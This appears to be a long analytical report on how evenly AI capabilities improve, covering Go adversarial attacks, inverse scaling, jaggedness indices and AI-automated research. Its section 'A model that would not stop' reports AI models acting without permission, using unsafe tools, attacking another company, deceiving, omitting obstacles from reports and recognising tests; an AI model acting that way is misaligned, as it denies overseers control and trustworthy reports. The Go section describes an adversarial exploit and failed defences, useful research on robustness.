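The models also barely experimented. Before each game, a player builds a deck, and the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. There are 32 basic types of deck, but every model used its favourite type for at least half of its practice games. This weakness may even have grown, since GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as the newer Opus 4.8.

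The models achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives when Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's advice. Epoch AI later wrote a guide with more specific instructions, which helped more, so the first gain was small partly because of the advice itself. Epoch AI also warned that the models might play better with a different harness, although its brief trials with other harnesses had made no significant difference.

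The July headline finding is now out of date, since Claude Opus 5.5 has done better with more practice. A forecast in July that learning from practice would stay flat would have been wrong within months. But rising first-game scores were no basis for predicting the change either, because they had been rising while learning from practice stayed flat.

### Superhuman at Go, except against bad players

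Go programs have been stronger than any human since the late 2010s. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings but lost easily to human amateurs.

In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. The attacking program let KataGo form a large ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounded the ring itself. KataGo played as if the ring were safe until it was too late to save it. People could learn this attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

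Ordinary progress can leave a flaw like this in place because a program's rating reflects its average results against the opponents it meets. Suppose there are 1,000 strategies and a program beats 999 of them. It will win 99.9% of its games against randomly chosen strategies and none against someone who has found the last one. More training against ordinary opponents could raise its rating without fixing the flaw.

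Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried to defend Go programs against adversarial attacks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). After adding each defence, they trained a new attacker against the improved program.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Train on positions that contain the trap | 91% |
| Train attacker and defender in turn, for nine rounds | 81% |
| Replace the type of neural network | 78% |

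The defences often stopped attacks the programs had already faced, but none withstood a new attacker. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

This evidence has two limitations. The attackers could practise against a fixed copy of their target for as long as they liked, which few real opponents can do. The results also date from 2022 to 2024, and Go programs trained since then may defend themselves better. Still, Go has simple rules and a clear winner, and developers can generate as many practice games as their computing power allows. Those are ideal conditions for training away a weakness, so the failure of three reasonable defences is evidence that making an AI system resistant to hostile opponents takes more than extra practice.

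### When larger models do worse

Some weaknesses get worse as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. McKenzie and colleagues ran a contest to find examples and described the 11 winning tasks in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). In one task, hindsight neglect, the model judges whether someone made a good decision. Suppose a man accepts a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10, and happens to win. The bet was bad, since it would lose him $89 on average, but larger models were more likely to call such a bet good because of how it turned out.

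McKenzie and colleagues suggest that such tasks often contain an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. Here, the easier task is to notice whether the man won or lost. A small model can do neither task and more or less guesses. A larger one can do only the easier task, so it gets the question wrong more often than it would by guessing.

This explanation implies that performance might recover once a model is good enough to do the harder task. *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the 11 tasks on models of up to 540 billion parameters, the largest of which had used five times as much computation as the largest in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose again on six tasks, got worse on four, and improved on one. GPT-4 later answered the hindsight questions almost perfectly, after successive earlier OpenAI models had done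 worse and worse.

Forecasters shouldn't extend a falling performance curve any more confidently than a rising one. If a model fails because it follows a shortcut, greater ability may eventually fix the failure. But the four tasks that hadn't recovered show that recovery isn't guaranteed at any particular model size, and forecasters can't tell from the falling part of a curve alone whether performance is about to improve.

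### A model that would not stop

Weaknesses in conduct differ from those above because a model may be able to stay within what its user has authorised and tell the truth about what it did, but still not do so. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported its actions. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it was more deceptive than the earlier model.

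Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes her as saying that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off.

Training an agent to persist could make it better at difficult work but also more likely to break rules. Suppose an agent receives 100 tasks that it can finish only by using a password it has no permission to use. If it gives up on 90 of them, it breaks the rules 10 times. If developers then train it to give up on only 10, it will break the rules 90 times, unless they also teach it to recognise obstacles it should respect.

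OpenAI's recent models have not moved steadily in either direction.

| Model | Date (2026) | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time in OpenAI's test, without the usual safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 0% on the same test |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | More deceptive than the earlier model; not released |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests, but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports |

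The first two figures come from OpenAI, which designed the test after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. They show a dramatic improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. But Mint reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out an unauthorised attack through other companies' software. A model can evidently learn to respect limits in one kind of situation and still ignore them in another.

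### Can developers train good conduct?

OpenAI researchers published encouraging results three months before the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. They mixed a small number of these conversations into a model's ordinary reinforcement learning, then compared it with a model trained with the same amount of computation but without them.

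The model trained on the extra material did better on 44 of 53 other tests, which covered deception, harmful advice, cheating on tasks and similar faults. If the training had made no difference, we would expect it to do better on about half. The result is hard to attribute to luck, even though the tests overlap and so aren't independent. The count doesn't measure how large the gains were.

Good conduct also carried over between subjects. Training only on health conversations improved honesty and reduced cheating elsewhere, and training with no health or science conversations still improved the model's answers about health. This transfer is very broad compared with that in the small models that learned mathematics without getting better at using tools. Bad conduct can carry over too. Other researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated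 settings.

The improved model was also harder to push into bad behaviour, both with hostile instructions and with further training on bad medical advice. The medical advice comparison is weaker evidence because the other model had received no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet separate the effect of the special material from that of reinforcement learning in general.

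These findings are compatible with the failure of GPT-6.1 Astra. They show that a model behaves better with the extra training than without it, but that model could still behave no better than its predecessor if developers have also made it more persistent and given it harder work. OpenAI hasn't said in its public account of the study whether GPT-6.1 Astra received this training, so we can't tell from the episode whether the method failed or was too weak to offset other changes.

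OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after shelving its predecessor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had also resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. Cutting off access limits the harm a model can do during training, but it doesn't make the model more trustworthy once customers connect it to the internet.

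Better test results may not show that a weakness has gone, either. According to the GPT-6.2 system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was in a test. If a model behaves well because it knows it is being checked, its score is little guide to how it will behave at work. Noticing what kind of situation they are in makes models more useful, but it can also make it harder to find out whether they still have a weakness.

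### What would it take to remove the limitations?

AISI's *Understanding AI Trajectories*, by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, sets out eight indicators of progress towards AI that could automate most mental work. The indicators are based on published studies, expert interviews and a workshop at the institute, and describe the situation as of September 2025. AISI's shorter *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* covers the findings under six headings.

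| Limitation | What would count as progress |
|---|---|
| Tasks whose results are hard to check | Wins in contests that need human judges, such as essay prizes |
| Tasks that take people a long time | Longer time horizons, in software and elsewhere |
| Messy surroundings | Better results in field tests, such as running a vending machine |
| Unreliable answers | Fewer invented facts and fewer errors in long chains of reasoning |
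| Learning on the job | Models that update themselves from experience in real use |
| Lack of original insight | More AI hypotheses that turn out to be right, and AI papers in leading journals |

Models have improved on some of the listed weaknesses more than others. Most of the experts considered the lack of original scientific insight a major shortcoming, but models have since helped to solve open problems in mathematics. A computer can often check the answer in mathematics, so these successes are weaker evidence of what models can do in biology or history. Learning from practice has also improved, at least in one board game, while consistency has changed much less.

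AISI's forecast for long tasks already looks too slow. It assumed that horizons would double every seven months, which would let models complete a month's work half the time by 2030. Claude Mythos has a measured horizon of 17 hours at that success rate, and a working month of about 167 hours is 3.3 doublings longer. Models would reach it in early 2028 if horizons doubled every seven months, or in 2027 if they doubled every four. At an 80% success rate, the horizon is 3 hours, so a month is 5.8 doublings away and models would reach it between early 2028 and late 2029. These dates are for software tasks like METR's, and they rest on a measurement that METR considers unreliable.

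The experts disagreed about what would remove the remaining limitations. Heitmann and colleagues attribute much of the progress so far to more computation, both for training models and for running them. They expect that to continue but are unsure how much of any further progress will also need new research. The disagreement is clearest over learning on the job. Larger context windows might be enough, and developers can get them largely by using more computation. But some experts thought AI could not match people across most mental work without continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from experience after its release. Current systems have no natural way to do this by themselves.

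AISI mostly interviewed people who already believed that larger language models would be enough to reach that level. Experts who think AI needs a fundamentally different approach would presumably have put more weight on new research.

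## Are capability profiles becoming more even?

A weak ability can improve quickly while strong ones improve even faster, so progress on individual weaknesses doesn't show whether the whole profile is becoming more even. To measure that, researchers have to put many abilities on a common scale and track them across several generations of models. A few groups have tried this since 2025 and reached different answers, partly because they chose different scales.

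### Counting in human standard deviations

A score of 75% may be superb on one test and poor on another, so raw percentages can't show how uneven a model is. Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, proposed in January 2026 to compare each score with people's scores on the same task. From the model's score x on task i they subtract the human average μ, then divide by the human standard deviation σ:

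$$z_i = \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

A z of 2 means two standard deviations above the average person, which is better than about 98% of people if human scores follow a bell curve. The next step is clipping. Any z above a limit C counts as C, and any z below −C counts as −C, with C = 3 as the suggested example. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores z′ over all N tasks:

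$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i-\bar z'\right)^2}$$

J can't exceed C, and it is 0 when the model is equally far above or below people at everything. Morris and colleagues calculate J for two Google models, using the AIME (a 15-question mathematics contest) and the first set of ARC puzzles.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
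| AIME 2025 score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | 75% |
| z on AIME | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| z on ARC-AGI-1 | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. The newer model is stronger at both tasks, and its profile is more even because its puzzle score rose by about 1.5 standard deviations while its mathematics score rose by only 0.3.

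Two tasks are too few to describe a profile, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate the method. If both models also had a z of −3 on a third task, J would rise from 2.05 for the older model to 2.19 for the newer one, which would then count as more jagged. Whether the index rises or falls can therefore depend on whether the tasks include a single weakness that hasn't improved.

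The mathematics score also had almost no room to rise. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within two questions, or about half a standard deviation, of full marks, while its puzzle score could rise by 2.6 standard deviations. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and a J of 0.47. As the two tests saturate, J must approach 0.47, even if the model's real mathematical ability is improving much faster than its other abilities.

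### How clipping smooths a profile

Clipping can create the same illusion even on tests where scores are well below the maximum. In this invented example, a strong ability gains two standard deviations with each generation and a weak ability gains one.

| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ability (z) | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Weak ability (z) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| J without clipping | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
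| J with a limit of 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The gap between the two abilities grows from 4 to 6, but the clipped index halves because the strong ability's score is already at the limit and only the weak one's can still change.

Without clipping, one vastly superhuman skill, such as mental arithmetic, would outweigh all the others, and a task on which all people score the same would produce an infinite z. Morris and colleagues suggest setting the limit C at the 99th or 99.9th percentile of people, which is 2.3 or 3.1. If C is 2.3, Gemini 3 Pro's mathematics score is already at the limit, so no later gain in mathematics would count.

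Whether to clip scores depends on the question. An employer who wants to know whether an AI still has gaps compared with people can ignore how far it exceeds them at arithmetic. A forecaster who wants to know whether improving an AI's strengths also improves its weaknesses needs the unclipped scores, because clipping removes the strengths' progress above human level.

### Ten abilities, two models

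*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader profile. It defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores ten broad abilities at up to 10 points each. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analysis of human test scores.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Change |
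|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | +7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | +30 |

The total score more than doubled in two years, while the scores for three abilities did not change. This is a counterexample to the idea that all abilities improve together, though the scoring is coarse. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got no points for avoiding invented facts, but a model can get better at this without earning any. The speed score also misses a change, because several of its tests involve images or sound, which GPT-4 couldn't handle and GPT-5 handled too slowly to earn points.

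Much of the 30-point improvement came from adding image and audio input. Vision and hearing account for 10 points, and working memory for pictures and mixed media accounts for another 2. GPT-4 scored zero on those because it could not take in images or sound, and OpenAI then built a model that could. These gains seem to come more from developers addressing a specific weakness than from progress in text also improving vision.

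The profile became slightly less even in absolute terms but more even relative to its average. On a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation across the ten abilities rose from 27 to 31. The average rose much faster, from 27 to 57, so the standard deviation fell from 100% of the average to 55%.

The cap of 10 points also affects the spread. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics for matching an educated adult, and a model that proves new theorems would get the same. The spread must be zero when the total is 0 or 100, and can be largest in the middle. The rise from 27 to 57 brought the total closer to the middle, so some increase in spread was to be expected. Later models will look more even as more of their abilities reach the cap.

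A system can have a high total score and still have a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a hypothetical system with a total of 90 and a zero for storing memories, which would have to relearn everything about a user's work in each session. If it scored perfectly on the other nine abilities, the standard deviation of its scores would be 30, almost the same as GPT-5's.

### When a strength can't make up for a weakness

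Adding up points treats ten extra points of mathematics as compensation for ten missing points of memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages that penalise imbalance:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here the s<sub>i</sub> are the n ability scores and p sets the penalty. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, the lowest scores count for more, and as p approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean. A system with scores of 90 and 10 gets 50 at p = 1, 30 at p = 0 and 18 at p = −1, while a system with two scores of 50 gets 50 at every value of p.

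Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. This gives GPT-5 a score of 24% and GPT-4 a score of 7%, compared with ordinary averages of 58% and 27%. (The 58% comes from an earlier version of the ten-ability scores.) GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 on both measures, but it looks much further from a complete set of human abilities on the penalised one.

This is a useful warning about averages, but the exact numbers mean little. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and no test can establish which tiny number is right. With Fourati's choice, GPT-5's geometric mean is 16%. A number a thousand times larger would still be negligible as a measure of memory, but it would double the result.

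### Which of the ten gaps need a breakthrough?

Khoja, a co-author of the ten-ability profile, and Hiscott go through its missing points one ability at a time in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). They think ordinary research and engineering will supply most of them, and their best evidence is the speed of recent gains. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025. People average 88.9%, so the gap shrank from 45 points to 18 in fifteen months. Khoja and Hiscott attribute the gap in hearing and speech to low priority at the large companies, citing a small start-up, Sesame AI, that had better voice models than any of them.

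They make an exception for storing new memories, which they think needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. In the meantime, developers can give a model more text to work with at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", a strength that covers for a missing ability, and argue that it won't scale to weeks of accumulated experience. The notes that models keep between games of Earthborne Rangers are probably a contortion too, but they seem to help. A model that relies on such notes would still score zero on a strict memory test, though an employer might not care how it remembers.

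Khoja puts a 50% chance on a company releasing a model with a total above 95 by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. Such a model would also have a more even profile, because the total covers ten equally weighted abilities and can't exceed 95 if any of them scores below 5 out of 10. Memory would therefore have to rise from 0 to at least 5. In a later note to readers of Khoja and Hiscott, he says newer models have made him more confident.

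Nobody can check this against official scores for those models. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used their published scores. The best-known profile of AI's abilities therefore covers only two points in time, and the later one is more than a year old.

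### Four axes and nine groups of people

A more recent attempt, from August 2026, extends the Epoch Capabilities Index from one axis to four and adds people as test-takers. One axis can't rank models and people together, because a single level of intelligence would mean that whoever is better at one test should also be better at another. The average person scores 77% on the first ARC puzzles, a level that took models years to reach. But on GPQA's hardest science questions, the best model scores 94.6%, specialists with doctorates score 81.2%, and highly educated people from other fields score only 21.9%, which is below chance.

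In the new index, each test-taker has four abilities, θ<sub>1</sub> to θ<sub>4</sub>. Each benchmark has a difficulty d and four weights, a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>4</sub>, which say how much it draws on each ability. If c is the score from pure guessing, then

$$\text{expected score} = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-(a_1\theta_1+a_2\theta_2+a_3\theta_3+a_4\theta_4-d)}}$$

On a test with four options per question, c is 0.25, and a test-taker whose weighted abilities equal the difficulty should score 62.5%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

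The formula adds the abilities together, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. If a benchmark gives two abilities a weight of 1 each, levels of 4 and 0 produce the same expected score as 2 and 2. That seems wrong for an expense claim, where even a perfect understanding of the rules doesn't help an agent that can't click the right button. The researchers tried a version in which a task needs all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge. A compromise between the two versions predicted scores less well than the original formula.

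The main difficulty is a lack of data. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score. That is about six scores per test-taker, from which the index has to estimate four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced two different sets of axes. The researchers therefore added two assumptions. The first ranks some groups of people, so that an expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis. The second nudges the estimates for each new model in a family, such as Claude Opus, above those for the previous model on every axis, with a bigger nudge when the gap between releases is longer.

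With both assumptions, all runs agreed on the axes, and the index predicted held-out scores far better than a single axis did. But the second assumption presupposes part of what a forecaster wants to test. When a new model has no scores on an axis, the index tends to rate it as improved there because newer models usually improve. Scores can override this, so the assumption matters most where there are the fewest scores.

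| Axis | Typical tests | Best models in August 2026 | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science questions, FrontierMath | Probably above all nine human groups | Already passed |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | About level with skilled generalists | Committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence | ARC puzzles, simple visual physics | Above the average person, below experts | Experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
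| Older question-answering tests | Reading and common-sense questions from before 2024 | Unknown, because nobody has run these tests on the newest models | None |

The projections extend the best models' recent rate of progress, measured over a year and a half. If they hold, AI will pass every human group on the first three axes by about mid-2028. Its profile could still be very uneven, because it may be much further ahead in science than in puzzles by then. Each axis also averages many tests, so a model could score higher than the experts on the agentic axis and still fail at a particular kind of office work.

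Six of the ten runs produced these results. The other four fitted the scores just as well but placed people differently. In those runs, the best models are about to pass every human group on the agentic axis but are still below the average person in fluid intelligence. So the available data don't show whether the best models of August 2026 were better or worse than an average person at abstract puzzles. The human levels on the agentic axis are based on only a few measurements, and the 95% ranges for the dates extend for several more years. The projections also predate GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September.

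In both solutions, AI is strongest relative to people at scientific questions, weaker at long practical tasks, and weakest at abstract puzzles. The label "scientific" overstates what the first axis measures, since its tests mostly reward remembering facts from many fields. Every model measured on this axis since 2023 has scored above the human groups.

### From a gap in level to a lag in time

Time horizons are a way to compare abilities without human percentiles. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had 50% horizons ranging from 50 to more than 200 minutes, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate.

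If two horizons have the same doubling time T, a difference in level converts into a lag in time. Let H<sub>A</sub> be the longer horizon and H<sub>B</sub> the shorter one. B has to double log<sub>2</sub>(H<sub>A</sub>/H<sub>B</sub>) times to reach A's present level, and each doubling takes T, so

$$\text{lag} = T \cdot \log_2\frac{H_A}{H_B}$$

A 64-fold difference is six doublings (2<sup>6</sup> = 64), so at four months per doubling, B is 24 months behind A. METR's range of 40 to 100 times corresponds to 21 to 27 months, which agrees with its own estimate of about two years. Even with a hundredfold difference, B would reach A's current level in little more than two years at this pace, but A would also have improved by then, and B would still be about two years behind.

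Later results fit this surprisingly well. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, completed 41.7% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, where the median task takes a skilled person 1.6 hours. With the slope METR assumed for computer use, this implies a 50% horizon of roughly an hour. Software horizons reached an hour in February 2025, about nineteen months earlier. The comparison is rough because Anthropic had modified the test, but it suggests that computer use has kept improving at the same pace and remains one to two years behind software.

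The conversion works only if the growth rates are equal. In the next table, A's horizon starts 64 times as long as B's and doubles every four months.

| B's doubling time | Time for B to reach A's present level | A's horizon divided by B's after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 18 months | 16 |
| 4 months | 24 months | 64 |
| 7 months | 42 months | 380 |
| 20 months | 10 years | 1,780 |

The last row uses a real growth rate. METR found that the distance Tesla's driver-assistance system drives before a person has to take over doubled about every 20 months. The data come from drivers' own reports, and METR thinks the self-driving company Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, so the rate may reflect one product more than driving in general. Still, it shows that an ability can improve exponentially and fall further behind every year. Even in the first row, where B grows faster than A, B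 takes six years to catch up completely.

METR found no domain in which progress had clearly stalled. But it studied very few domains with short time horizons, so it could not say whether the weakest abilities tend to catch up or stagnate. It also suspected that people build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, which would leave slow domains out of the comparison.

Some of the underlying data are rough. For one set of mathematics problems, METR's Thomas Kwa estimated how long people take by timing himself on 28 of them. Most of the benchmarks provide only an overall score, so METR had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

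Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, gives an even more extreme example of how much horizons depend on the domain. A similar analysis of chess would have given the computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. Ho also expected scores on the original OSWorld tasks to rise from a little over 40% in spring 2025 to more than 85% by the end of that year. They reached 85% around June 2026, about six months later than he expected.

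In a discussion under Ho's essay, Kwa predicted that economically valuable tasks would be harder for AI by a constant factor, but that AI performance on them would improve at similar rates. A commenter expected slower improvement on tasks closer to real economic output. If Kwa is right, AI will overcome almost every weakness after a delay of known length. METR expects time horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A gap of three orders of magnitude is about ten doublings, which would take 40 months at four months per doubling. If the commenter is right, the delay keeps growing and can't be calculated from today's difference in level.

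### More even in what units?

Even with perfect data, the answer would depend on the choice of units. Suppose A has a horizon of 128 minutes, B has a horizon of 2 minutes, and both horizons double every four months for two years. The last two rows use the relationship between task length and success that METR assumed for computer use.

| | Now | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon of A | 128 minutes | 137 hours |
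| Horizon of B | 2 minutes | 128 minutes |
| Difference | 126 minutes | 134 hours |
| Ratio | 64 | 64 |
| Gap in success on one-hour tasks | 61 points | 33 points |
| Gap in success on ten-hour tasks | 20 points | 70 points |

The gap has grown enormously in minutes but hasn't changed as a ratio or as a lag in months. It has shrunk on a benchmark of one-hour tasks, because A is close to the maximum score, and more than tripled on a benchmark of ten-hour tasks. All of these descriptions are correct, so a claim that AI is becoming more or less jagged means very little without a stated measure.

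*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the steady line of the Epoch Capabilities Index and the steep curve of time horizons show essentially the same overall progress on different vertical axes. To measure evenness, a researcher needs a unit that means the same amount of improvement in mathematics as in bookkeeping, which is even harder to find than a good unit for overall progress.

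Dividing by the human standard deviation gives different tests a shared unit, but the size of that unit depends on how much people's scores vary. On some simple visual tests, nearly everyone gets full marks. If people average 99.9% with a standard deviation of one point, a model that scores 95% is almost five standard deviations below the human average, although it makes only one mistake in twenty. On the AIME, where people's scores vary a lot, one standard deviation is nearly a quarter of the maximum score.

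A model's measured jaggedness also depends on which people set the human baseline. Morris and colleagues put the human average on ARC-AGI-1 at 64.2%, while the four-axis index uses 77% for average people and 98% for science and engineering graduates. If we keep the same standard deviation, Gemini 3 Pro's jaggedness index is 0.91 with the 64.2% baseline, 1.19 with 77% and 1.65 with 98%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's index rises by the same amounts, so the newer model is smoother by about 0.6 with all three baselines. With more tasks, the choice of baseline could change which model looks smoother.

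Some findings don't depend on the units. Most of the weak abilities that researchers have followed did improve, including vision, spatial reasoning and computer use. The score for storing memories was zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, which is no progress on any scale with the same zero point. These results support a forecast that most weak abilities will keep improving, but they give much less support to a forecast that the differences between abilities will disappear. The apparent smoothing in the January example came from two tests, one of them nearly saturated. The two-year lag in computer use is evidence that this ability is improving without catching up to the stronger ones.

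### The scores nobody has collected

To find out whether profiles are evening out, researchers would have to choose a list of abilities in advance and test every major model on all of them. The tests would have to be hard enough that scores on the strongest abilities can keep rising, and the scores should be reported before any clipping. The same groups of people should also take every test. At present, average people have mostly taken tests that are easy for humans and experts have mostly taken hard ones, so the human profile in these comparisons combines results from different people.

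Some of the missing scores would be easy to get. Researchers could run the older question-answering tests in the four-axis index on the newest models. The ten-ability profile takes more manual work, but Hendrycks and colleagues described its tasks in enough detail for others to do the grading. A third column for GPT-6.2 Astra would show whether the three abilities whose scores did not change between 2023 and 2025 have started to improve.

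## Would AI that does AI research remove the remaining weaknesses?

AI systems have lost many of their old weaknesses because people noticed them, worked out the cause and trained better models. AI now does a growing share of that work itself. If it could do all of it, perhaps it would also repair whatever is still weak. The argument has three premises:

1. AI will become at least as good at AI research as the people who do it now.
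2. Research can find a fix for any remaining weakness.
3. Someone will direct the research at those weaknesses.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea that machines could improve machines to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and that an intelligence explosion would follow. It also quotes a May 2026 forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Toner calls it a "canonical anti-jagged view" that automated research will make AI good at everything it is now bad at.

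The argument doesn't depend on a single level of intelligence or on transfer between skills. Suppose bookkeeping has nothing in common with programming, and training a model on one doesn't improve it at the other. An AI that does research could still write bookkeeping exercises, build simulated accounts and train a model on them, as people do today. This would work even in Burnham's contingent world, where every improvement takes its own work, because AI would do that work. So most of the evidence against the other links between abilities doesn't count against this one, which has to be tested separately.

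### What Anthropic reports about its own research

The first premise looks most plausible for engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems in May 2026. The company also tests each new model by giving it a program that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

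Anthropic says Claude is much weaker at choosing goals, and that people still have better "research taste", which means knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. It suggests taste may be another ability that AI lacks at first and later acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. This suggestion repeats the argument from past weaknesses and applies it to the ability that is supposed to remove the other weaknesses.

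Anthropic has some direct evidence that taste is improving. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the model's suggestion with the person's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly, so a model could win most of the comparisons and still make worse choices than the person over a whole project.

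In September 2026 Anthropic also published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At the next level, full autonomy, the system would find the problem, decide what to do, and test and deploy a solution without human involvement (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*). Claude hadn't reached that level in any of the work Anthropic measured.

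All these figures are self-reports from the company that sells the model, and the index relies on internal records such as Slack messages. The index measures how people and Claude divide the work, so it can rise without research getting faster or better.

### Good engineering, rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested research judgement from outside the companies. They took the central question from each of two unpublished research papers, one about controlling the character traits of language models and the other about detecting when tables of data have changed in ways that could mislead a model. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors to answer each question and write a paper. The original researchers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

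The agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments, except that people had to fix a fault in the harness. But both graders clearly rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the researchers' own early ones, and dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

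The agents could also ask a copy of the model to review their drafts. This reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they never went on to try a new approach. So an AI system can identify what is wrong with its work and still not fix it. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better research agents. But these results don't show that this reviewer is reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right about them.

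The study covers only two questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the researchers disclose that they had already argued publicly that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon, and Toner is a co-author. GPT-5.6 Sol made most of the same mistakes on one of the questions, but newer models have come out since. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had restricted the model's ability to do frontier AI research.

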